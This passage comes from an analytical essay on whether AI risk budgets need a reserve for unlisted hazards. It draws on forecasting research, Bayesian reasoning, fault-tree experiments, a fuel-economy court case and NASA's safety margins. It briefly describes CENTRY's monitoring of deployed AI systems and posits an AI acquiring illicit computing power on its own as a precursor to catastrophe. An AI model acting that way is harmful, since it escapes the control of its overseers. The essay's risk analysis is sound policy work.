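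The institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI's abilities, adoption and effects (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Narayanan is a co-author, which is consistent with his and Kapoor's view that AI milestones are worth forecasting because people can soon check the results.

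In May and June 2026 the panel also estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an earlier forecast about progress, and these are again medians, which don't show how far the experts disagreed.

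The reserve would also depend on which experts the regulator consulted. A survey of AI researchers, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. One explanation is that people worry more as they learn more. Another, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour for the safety community, is that worried people are more likely to join it and then reinforce each other's fears. The regulator would have to decide between these explanations before choosing a panel.

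Defenders of forecasting can fairly reply that a crowd may be accurate even when its members disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, not an error that most of the crowd shares, and nobody can tell how much of the error is shared when the events are unprecedented.

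### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is not enough reason to trust forecasters who have no theory, because it cannot reveal whether they exaggerate small risks. They construct an example to show why.

Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better score?

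The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Write $\epsilon$ for G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ in only a fraction $\epsilon$ of their forecasts, and by very little even there. Narayanan and Kapoor give the order of magnitude of F's average advantage over all events, and working out the constants gives

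$$\text{logarithmic: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{4} = 0.000025 \qquad \text{Brier: } \frac{\epsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single forecast's score at about 0.1, so the average over $N$ forecasts has a random error of about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. This error must be much smaller than F's advantage for the advantage to be detectable. That takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and $1/\epsilon^6$ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

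These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, and either could score better simply by getting an easier set. If both forecast the same events, they get identical scores wherever they agree, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong for rare events that happen often enough somewhere, such as house fires or engine failures.

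It is still about right for AI catastrophes, since nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts of those. The regulator also needs a finer distinction than the one between F and G. Suppose one forecaster puts unlisted risk at 20 in 100,000 a year, another puts it at 50 in 100,000, and the first is right. The regulator would need results from more than 30,000 models, each running for a year, to have a 95% chance of finding this out from the forecasters' scores.

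Underestimates, by contrast, can show up at once. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity and can never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that uncertain forecasters will protect themselves by reporting the high end of their range. They qualify this in a footnote, saying that the scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of the range, while the median may be closer to what the forecaster really believes. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million would do best to report about 0.5%.

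For a risk budget, though, 0.5% is the correct figure. If a regulator approved many models like this, and half carried a 1% risk, about one in 200 of them would cause a catastrophe. A mean that seems too high next to the median may simply reflect how much harm the worse possibility would do.

The tournament's resolved questions support the general worry about track records, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on long-term risk. The results give less support to the idea that forecasters generally err on the side of alarm. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters, who gave the lower risks, underestimated it more. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard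 in July 2025. A regulator should therefore hesitate to assume that the lower risk estimate is safer to rely on, although underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating danger.

Some of this difficulty remains when a reserve is adopted as a rule. A regulator can observe the losses from delaying useful models, but will usually see years without a serious incident whether the reserve is the right size or far too large.

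### When the starting assumption survives

Bayes's theorem has a convenient form for comparing two hypotheses:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{first hypothesis})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{second hypothesis})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. People who start with very different estimates will converge if the evidence keeps producing ratios well away from 1, but will stay roughly where they began if the ratio stays close to 1.

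Suppose two assessors agree that unlisted hazards add an annual risk of catastrophe of either 50 or 20 in 100,000. One is 90% confident in the higher figure, so her average is 47, and the other is 90% confident in the lower, so his is 23. If the listed risk is 60 and the tolerance is 100 on the same scale, the model fails with her reserve and passes with his. A year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of 0.9995 to 0.9998, or about 0.9997, so neither estimate changes noticeably. Even after a thousand such years, hers would have fallen only to 46 and his to 22, and the decision would still depend on what each of them assumed at the start.

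*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, makes a general argument of this kind about AI. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific approaches converge on it as evidence comes in, as they do for asteroid impacts. It argues that the history of AI so far fits a theory that predicts catastrophe about as well as one that predicts none, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a precise probability mostly reflects the theory a person started with.

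The essay traces these starting points to people's basic picture of AI. Bostrom has compared building highly capable AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, has compared it to an approaching asteroid. Each picture makes some futures easier to describe than others, and a reasoner who prefers simple explanations will start by giving the easily described ones a higher probability.

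Even striking new evidence may not bring the two sides together. In one of the essay's examples, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One side concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them and raises its estimate of the risk, while the other expects the shock to prompt governments to act and lowers its estimate. If events like this widen the gap more often than they narrow it, the two sides will never agree. Discovering a new hazard could divide assessors over a reserve in the same way.

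The tournament results fit this account. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely moved either side. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought AI sceptics and worried forecasters together to look for the sources of their disagreement. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the institute could expect to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

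But stubbornness would produce much the same result as uninformative evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The format may also have contributed. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained that notes were hastily written and that they waited over a week for a response to their own notes.

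The main weakness of the argument from priors is that there is evidence besides quiet years. In the search described earlier, a find had a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a badly incomplete list. Even an assessor who began 90% confident that the list was nearly complete would be undecided after such a find. This only works if both sides agree beforehand on how good the search is, which may be hard.

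*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own, and on what observing it would mean. If they could, their probabilities would begin to converge. The argument therefore gives a regulator reason to distrust an estimate made today, but it doesn't show that every future estimate will be as bad.

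The essay's second argument, which matters less here, is that no finite period of observation can confirm a catastrophe defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because humanity might always recover later. A budget that counts deaths within a given year avoids this problem.

### How people hear a number

Critics also worry about how people will interpret a figure published by a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor say people have a strong bias towards treating a numerical risk estimate as better founded than a verbal one. This is plausible, since most probabilities people meet in daily life come from some established method, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite no experiment to support it.

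The tournament's organisers did test how the format of a question changes the number people give. In the results titotal quotes, 912 college graduates who were asked for percentages gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organisers then gave the same group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than the first AI figure.

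The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which was responsible. Either way, a regulator that set its reserve by surveying the public would get a number that depended mostly on how it designed the questionnaire. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, an employee suggested that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because they already have considered views or more practice with small probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this. The experiment also studied only people who produce numbers, so it gives no evidence that readers trust those numbers too much.

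A number can also be uninformative. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Experts were baffled, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

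Words are no clearer than numbers. In 1999 Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, published the results of asking 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases like "probably" and "highly unlikely", and their answers for the same phrase varied widely. An official who calls unlisted risk "negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and can't be held to the claim because nobody can tell which.

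Defenders of forecasting mainly argue that it makes forecasters accountable, because when someone changes a recorded estimate, others can ask why. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. A published reserve would similarly let people ask why a regulator raised its figure after one incident but not after another, though they could not check the figure against the outcome as quickly as they could with the invasion forecast.

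### Reasons the public can examine

Even if a regulator's figure were honest, clearly labelled and free of false precision, Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the regulator using it to restrict anyone. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that imposes a burdensome rule therefore owes an explanation to the people it burdens. If the rule rests on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that explanation, and a forecaster who relies on intuition cannot.

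Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many people and companies benefit from these models and would lose those benefits because of a speculative danger. A developer that a reserve of 50 keeps out of the market would also lose out because of a speculative danger. If the regulator says only that 50 was the median answer of its panel, the developer has nothing to examine or dispute.

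The principle doesn't rule out acting on a guess when the reasons for it are public. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the tournament for publishing participants' reasoning in detail, and say that policymakers should decide whether a forecast's justification meets their standard. A regulator could publish the search it carried out, the values it assumed for $m$ and $r$, and the arguments for other values. A developer that disagreed could then challenge the search or the assumed values.

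A stronger reply is that the unreliability of forecasts counts against reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. In the invented example, approving the model implies that unlisted hazards add no more than 40 in 100,000. If nobody can support a figure of 50, it is hard to see how anyone could support a figure of 40 or less. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If the evidence is too thin to estimate the risk, they need to explain how it can show whether a policy would raise or lower that risk.

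In a footnote, they set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that the burden of proof falls on the people calling for restrictions, who must justify their numbers. This is a reasonable default for most products, but it is less obviously right for one that might kill thousands of people who never agreed to the risk, because their freedom is at stake too. The unreliability of forecasts can't settle who should bear the burden, because it leaves both sides unable to prove their case.

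Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies might be one. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release can't always find such a policy. Blocking the model needlessly deprives people of something useful if unlisted risk is negligible, and approving it exposes them to serious danger if the risk is high.

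Unlike the complaint that nothing supports the estimate, the demand for public reasons applies to every figure, including one adopted openly as a rule.

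## The case that no number means zero

A regulator that sets no reserve may believe it has avoided choosing a number. Defenders of a reserve say that it has chosen zero, and that it owes the public reasons for zero just as it would for 20 or 50. Their argument, which NASA has made about spacecraft, has four premises:

1. Regulators decide whether to accept a model by comparing the sum of its assessed risks with a tolerance.
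2. Any hazard they leave out of the sum counts as zero.
3. The risk from unlisted hazards is not zero.
4. An explicit figure is better than a false zero.

If all four are true, a regulator ought to include a reserve. The point about omissions holds for anyone who applies the budget rule literally, because leaving out the reserve gives the same test as setting it to zero. But not everyone applies that rule, and some who do may already have made their estimates higher than necessary.

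### Decisions that involve no total

Hardly any AI developers add up their risks and compare the total with a tolerance. Most published frameworks instead sort models into capability tiers. For example, if testers find that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company moves it to a higher tier and must add that tier's safeguards, such as tighter security. Since the company never calculates a total risk, leaving out an unlisted hazard can't make the total too low.

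A hazard nobody has thought of would still trigger none of such a company's safeguards, because it belongs to no tier. The company could take precautions that don't require a description of the hazard, such as monitoring all use of a model or releasing it to a few customers first.

Having no number can hide a serious risk even when nobody has assumed that the risk is zero. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) noted that engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam, although about 1 in 300 failed when first filled. The argument that leaving a hazard out of a total implicitly counts it as zero doesn't apply to these engineers, because they hadn't calculated a total.

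### CENTRY's budget

The argument applies to CENTRY, the proposal for monitoring AI systems in use, because Banerjee and Raju use a total, $B$, which is the sum of their limits for datasets, hardware and models.

Some other terms in their mathematics could be mistaken for a reserve for unlisted hazards. One is $\varepsilon$, an allowance for interactions between the components. Banerjee and Raju assume that total risk exceeds the sum of the component risks by at most $\varepsilon$, and show that if the components very probably stay within their limits, total risk very probably stays within $B + \varepsilon$. If the limits add up to 100 and interactions could add at most 20, total risk very probably stays within 120. To turn the allowance into a reserve, Banerjee and Raju would have to cut the limits to a total of 80, so that total risk stayed within 100.

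They do reserve a margin for estimation errors. CENTRY tries to keep the probability that a component exceeds its limit below a set ceiling. If the ceiling is 5% and CENTRY's estimates may be one percentage point too low, it must keep its estimate at or below 4%. This is the same kind of subtraction as $T - R$, but it protects against mistakes about components that are already in the budget.

CENTRY also scores how surprising a system's behaviour is:

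$$\hat S_t = -\log p_{\text{pred}}(y_t)$$

Here $p_{\text{pred}}(y_t)$ is the probability that CENTRY assigned in advance to the behaviour it then observed. An unlisted hazard might well show up first as a high score. Banerjee and Raju use the score to direct extra investigation, not to measure risk, because odd behaviour can be harmless and harmful behaviour can be predictable. CENTRY then attributes the behaviour to the datasets, the hardware, the models or the system's ordinary interaction with its surroundings, and has no category for any other cause.

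Banerjee and Raju could reply that dividing risk by source leaves less room for omissions than dividing it by type of harm. A new kind of failure inside the model would fall under the model's limit even if nobody had named it. This is an advantage, provided the estimate of the model's risk rises when the failure appears. That may not happen soon enough, since CENTRY learns to trace behaviour to its causes partly from records of experiments and past incidents, which can't include a failure nobody has seen. Banerjee and Raju themselves call the division into three components a first approximation.

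### A court that rejected zero

The Ninth Circuit, a U.S. federal appeals court for the western states, dealt with an omission of this kind in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets fuel-economy standards.

In April 2006 the agency issued standards for light trucks. It started from the manufacturers' plans and added fuel-saving technologies, cheapest first, until the cost of the next one equalled its benefit. Besides fuel savings, it put a money value on crashes, noise and pollution from refineries. It put no value on reducing carbon dioxide emissions, saying that published estimates varied so widely that the value was "too uncertain" to include.

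Leaving the value out had the same effect as entering zero. Each technology looked less worthwhile than it would have with any positive value for carbon, so the calculation favoured a weaker standard. One comment on the draft rule accused the agency of a double standard for dismissing the costs of warming as uncertain while relying on the car industry's uncertain projections of economic hardship.

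The court ruled against the agency. According to ELAW's *Ctr. for Biol. Diversity v. Natl. Hwy. Transp. Safety Bd*, a case summary from an environmental lawyers' network, the judges accepted that the value could fall within a range but held that it was certainly not zero. They also rejected the agency's argument that the range was too wide to choose a figure. ELR's *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Admin*, a digest of the ruling, says the court sent the rule back to the agency and lists the missing carbon value as one of several reasons.

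This case gives defenders of a reserve considerable support. The agency compared totals, omitting a value had the same effect as setting it to zero, and the judges refused to accept uncertainty as an excuse. But the agency had a range of published values available, and the petitioners had supplied peer-reviewed figures. Researchers had derived such estimates from the damage emissions cause, the cost of avoiding them and the cost of storing carbon. A regulator of AI has no comparable literature on unlisted hazards, so it would have to produce the first estimate itself.

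The legal test also applies to any figure the regulator chooses. The Ninth Circuit asked for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An unexplained reserve of 50 could fail that test as easily as an unexplained zero. A regulator might pass it with no reserve if it gave good reasons for dealing with unlisted hazards in some other way.

### Margins already in the estimates

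One such reason would be that the budget already has a margin. Suppose that the assessors' best estimates for the listed hazards add up to $Q$, but they deliberately report higher figures that add up to $Q + M$. The model passes if

$$Q + M \le T, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad Q \le T - M$$

The extra caution $M$ has the same effect as a reserve of that size. In the invented example, the assessors reported 20, 15 and 25, a total of 60. If their best estimates were 10, 8 and 12, which total 30, the implicit margin would be the other 30. Suppose those best estimates are correct and unlisted hazards add 60. The true total is then 90, and the regulator is right to approve the model without a reserve. If it added a reserve of 50 to the cautious estimates, it would refuse a model that is within its tolerance.

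Anyone can claim afterwards that their estimates were cautious, so a regulator needs a way to check. The simplest way is to have assessors write down their best estimate next to the cautious one before they know whether the model passes. The fuel-economy rule included a margin that outsiders could check. Making a truck lighter saves fuel but may make it less safe in a crash. A study found that removing weight from trucks above 3,900 pounds had no net effect on safety. Because that figure was uncertain, the agency considered weight reduction only for trucks above 5,000 pounds. It based the extra 1,000 pounds or so on the error range of a related estimate in the same study. The agency published both weights and its reasoning, so a reader can work out the size of the margin and dispute it.

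The regulator must then ask what else the margin has to cover. The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice, for instance, is also meant for faulty tests and weak safeguards. If those problems could use up 25 of the 30, only 5 is left for unlisted hazards. Two officials may each count on the same 30, one for weak safeguards and the other for unlisted hazards, without noticing that it can't fully cover both.

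A strict tolerance needs a different check, because there is no second estimate to compare it with. The officials who set it can say what they would have accepted if they had known the list of hazards was complete. If they would have accepted 150, a tolerance of 100 contains a margin of 50 for unlisted hazards. If they would still have chosen 100, it contains no such margin, however strict it looks. Officials defending an earlier decision have a reason to say 150, so the answer is more credible if it appears in the record of the original decision.

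### What people make of a missing branch

Few critics would defend zero as an estimate, since it is correct only if the list of hazards is certain to be complete. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts had missed something important. People were using the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Even so, a false zero is sometimes harmless. In the invented example, it leads to the wrong decision only if unlisted hazards add more than 40.

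Experiments suggest that people allow too little for what a list leaves out, which weakens a critic's possible reply that officials know their list is incomplete and allow for this when they read the total. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a version without three of the six named branches. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

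People who saw a shortened diagram should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems". The last column below shows how large that category would have been if they had agreed with the people who saw the full diagram:

| Group | Missing branches | Given to "other" | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
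| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. Students who saw the full diagram blamed the battery for 26.4% of failures, while those who saw the first shortened version blamed it for 43.2%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did only somewhat better than the students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. A regulator who reads a short list of hazards could similarly conclude that the model is safer overall.

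None of the groups treated the missing causes as zero, but they gave "other" only about 30% to 50% of the amount it should have received, despite a warning and a separate line for omissions. This suggests that a regulator could add a line for unlisted hazards to its budget and still put too little in it.

The groups with shortened diagrams were small. The figures in the last column come from other participants' judgements, not from records of breakdowns, so the experiments show that the diagram changed people's answers but not which answers were right. People who saw the full diagram may have overestimated the causes it named, since *Fault Trees* also reports that people considered a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches.

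Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low figures: availability, ambiguity and credibility. If the explanation is availability, the missing causes don't come to mind, and a regulator's best response would be a more thorough search for hazards. If it is ambiguity, people are unsure where a cause belongs, and someone who thinks of a faulty ignition wire might count it under the battery. Some of the missing risk would then already be in the total, and a reserve would count it twice. If it is credibility, people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, so a professional-looking risk assessment could make its readers less alert to omissions.

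Every mechanic knows about ignition faults and could have remembered that missing branch with a little effort, but nobody can remember a hazard that no one has thought of. People may therefore underestimate unlisted AI hazards by more than they underestimated the missing causes of car trouble. Fear might also make them overestimate unlisted hazards. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated that botulism killed 183 people a year in the United States, when the true number was about 2. Assessors who exaggerate frightening listed hazards in this way would accidentally create an implicit margin.

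### How far off a reserve can be

The remaining premise, that an explicit figure is better than a false zero, is too strong. Write $u$ for the true risk from unlisted hazards. An estimate of zero is wrong by $u$, and a reserve of $R$ is wrong by the difference between $R$ and $u$. The reserve is closer to the truth when

$$|R - u| < u, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad 0 < R < 2u$$

A reserve that is too low is always more accurate than zero by this measure. In the car experiments, if 44.1% was right, the mechanics' 21.5% was too low by 22.6 percentage points, but zero would have been too low by 44.1. A reserve that is too high is more accurate than zero only if it is less than twice the true risk, so a reserve of 50 is more accurate only if unlisted hazards add more than 25.

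The table shows what happens in the invented example, with a tolerance of 100 and a listed risk of 60 that the assessors have got right:

| True unlisted risk | True total | Error of zero | Error of 50 | No reserve | Reserve of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 5 | 45 | Pass, correctly | Fail, wrongly |
| 30 | 90 | 30 | 20 | Pass, correctly | Fail, wrongly |
| 60 | 120 | 60 | 10 | Pass, wrongly | Fail, correctly |

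If unlisted hazards add 5, a reserve of 50 is ten times too large and leads the regulator to refuse an acceptable model. If they add 60, a regulator with no reserve approves a model that exceeds the tolerance by 20, and the reserve prevents this. The middle row, where they add 30, is more awkward for defenders of the reserve. A reserve of 50 is closer to the true figure than zero is, but it leads to the wrong decision and zero leads to the right one, because the decision depends only on whether the figure used is above or below 40.

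Defenders of a reserve could measure error by ratio, as people often do with very small probabilities. Zero is then infinitely far from any positive number, so every positive reserve has a smaller error than zero. But this is too weak to justify a useful reserve, because it holds even for a reserve of 0.001, which would almost never change a decision.

They have a better argument, based on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that 5 and 60 are equally likely. A reserve of 50 is then wrong by 27.5 on average and zero by 32.5, so the two are about equally accurate. But if approving a dangerous model is much worse than refusing a safe one, the regulator has good reason to prefer the reserve, and might still prefer it if 5 were several times as likely as 60. This argument depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, which the four premises leave out.

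Defenders could also choose a reserve small enough to avoid the objection. If they can show that unlisted hazards add at least 5, any reserve below 10 is certain to be more accurate than zero. But even a reserve of 10 would leave 90 for listed hazards, and the model in the example would still pass. Only a reserve above 40 would stop it. To show that such a reserve is more accurate than zero, defenders would need evidence that unlisted hazards add more than 20. To show that stopping the model is correct, they would need evidence that unlisted hazards add more than 40, this model's break-even value.

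## Estimating the reserve from past systems and expert judgement

AI has no record of catastrophes from which a regulator could estimate the risk from unlisted hazards. Engineers working for NASA have estimated unknown risk from the histories of rockets and nuclear reactors, where they can compare an assessment's predictions with what happened. Other people have relied on expert judgement.

In 2009, NASA's safety advisory panel recommended that the agency state how much risk it would accept on human flights, and NASA agreed to set limits. These limits apply to the actual risk, including risks that analysts don't know about and so can't assess. *Evolution of Risk Management at NASA* (Dezfuli, 2012) describes how NASA allows for these unknown risks by subtracting a "safety performance margin" from the limit. Anyone who claims that a spacecraft is safe enough must then show that the known risk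 is within the reduced limit and that the margin is large enough to cover the unknown risk. This is the budget rule with $T - R$ on the right-hand side.

### Comparing predictions with accidents

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) is the fullest attempt to work out the size of the margin. It defines the margin ratio as the risk from unknown and underestimated causes divided by the assessed risk from known causes. NASA still teaches the method. In an example from *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024), analysts put the chance of losing a crew at 1 in 100, but experience with similar systems suggests the true figure is five times as high. The risk from unknown and underestimated causes is then 4 in 100, and the margin ratio is 4.

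The Space Shuttle provides the most detailed evidence. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA built a full risk model of the Shuttle, which analysts later used to calculate the risk of each earlier flight. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to see what a good assessment would have found at the time. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have shown.

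The estimate for rockets used launch records for 19 systems from 1957 to 1999. About 28% of the systems' first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The Soviet Union developed its Molniya and Soyuz rockets in a great hurry, and their initial risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk. The Delta did much better because its engineers started from the existing Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

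Nuclear power gives a similar figure. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US government assessment, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years of operation, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 years of operation, ten times the predicted rate.

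Three accidents are a small sample, though. If the study's figure had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the predicted rate to nearly twelve times it. The study also concerned American reactors, while the count includes an accident at a Soviet one.

The rocket figures are weaker still, because nobody had done a risk assessment for most of the older launchers. Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the failures themselves. They attributed the steep early fall in the failure rate to engineers fixing unknown problems, and used the slow later decline to estimate the known risk. They calculated the initial failure rate from each rocket's first ten failures, which Atlas reached within 19 flights. They acknowledge that other methods give significantly higher or lower rates.

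### The scale and what it does to the example

Benjamin and colleagues turn these cases into a scale, which depends on how new and complex a system is, how much time pressure its makers are under, and how they manage safety. If $L$ is the listed risk and $k$ the margin ratio, unlisted and underestimated hazards add $kL$. A model then passes if

$$L + kL \le T, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad L \le \frac{T}{1+k}$$

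The last column below gives this cap for the invented example, where the tolerance is 100 in 100,000:

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main evidence | Cap on listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 operations of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk now level | Shuttle and rockets after 125 flights | 100 |
| About 1 | New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta | 50 |
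| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and weaker priority for safety, or heavy time pressure and safety first | Atlas; Shuttle with its later improvements | 33 |
| About 4 | New technology, heavy time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle | 20 |
| Up to 9 | The same under extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Molniya and Soyuz | 10 |

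The model in the example has a listed risk of 60, so its estimated total is 120 at a ratio of 1 and 300 at a ratio of 4. Because it fails at every ratio from 1 upwards, the regulator doesn't have to choose between 1 and 9. It only has to decide whether the ratio is above two-thirds, the point at which the total reaches 100.

The evidence for the bottom of the scale is inconsistent. Benjamin and colleagues say that Delta's initial risk from all causes was about equal to its known risk, which would make its margin ratio about 0. Yet they cite Delta as the evidence for a ratio of 1. They may have rounded up out of caution, and they describe the whole scale as a guideline. In the example, however, the model passes with a ratio of 0 and fails with a ratio of 1.

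An advanced AI model would probably belong much higher on the scale. Its developers are usually racing competitors, the technology is new, and they keep making it larger without fully understanding how it works. Benjamin and colleagues include "scaling beyond the domain of knowledge" in their list of warning signs. A regulator who applied the scale without adjustment would use a ratio of at least 2, and more likely 4. A ratio of 4 leaves 20 for listed hazards.

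NASA's handbook also shows how to divide a tolerance among individual risks after making an allowance of this kind. With $N$ significant risks, each may have at most

$$\frac{T}{N(1+k)}$$

In the handbook's example, a project accepts a 10% chance of exceeding its maximum budget. It has three significant cost risks and allows for unknown ones worth half the known total, so the limit for each risk is 10% divided by 4.5, or about 2.2%. This is very close to a risk budget with a reserve, although it concerns money. Under the same rule, the limit for each hazard in the AI example would be 22 in 100,000. The model would fail because its loss-of-control risk is 25 in 100,000, even though its total risk of 60 is below the overall cap of 67.

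### Whether the ratios carry over to AI

The usefulness of a ratio depends on the quality of the assessment it multiplies. Benjamin and colleagues say that their ratios do not apply if the assessment knowingly leaves out potentially important sources of risk, and that the assessment's results should be consistent with those for comparable systems with long records. Early estimates for the Shuttle show why this matters. In 1982 a consultancy used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by five would have given between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, still far below the 1 in 12 that analysts later calculated. In 1983 another analyst, who made more use of data, arrived at about 1 in 35.

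AI assessments do not meet this condition. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), comprehensive AI risk modelling is "still in its infancy", and researchers often develop scenarios and probabilities separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers can specify in advance how nuclear and aerospace systems might fail, but not how general-purpose AI might fail in open-ended environments. Some developers also deliberately leave out hazards, as Cohere does with radiological and nuclear risks.

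A reserve set as a ratio of the listed risk shrinks when the list omits a hazard, as the safety margin in the EU Code does. At a ratio of 1, the careless developer that never thought of loss of control would pass with an estimated total of 70, while a developer that listed all three hazards for an identical model would fail with 120.

The ratios also include hazards that were known but underestimated. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the spacecraft. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call both hazards underappreciated rather than unknown, and suggest that testing had exposed most of the unknown hazards before the first flight.

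The Shuttle's ratio of 4 comes from underestimated hazards, so it doesn't directly support a reserve held only for unlisted ones. Using it could also lead a regulator to count the same protection twice. If assessors have already raised their figure for loss of control in case they had underestimated it, applying a ratio of 4 allows for that error again.

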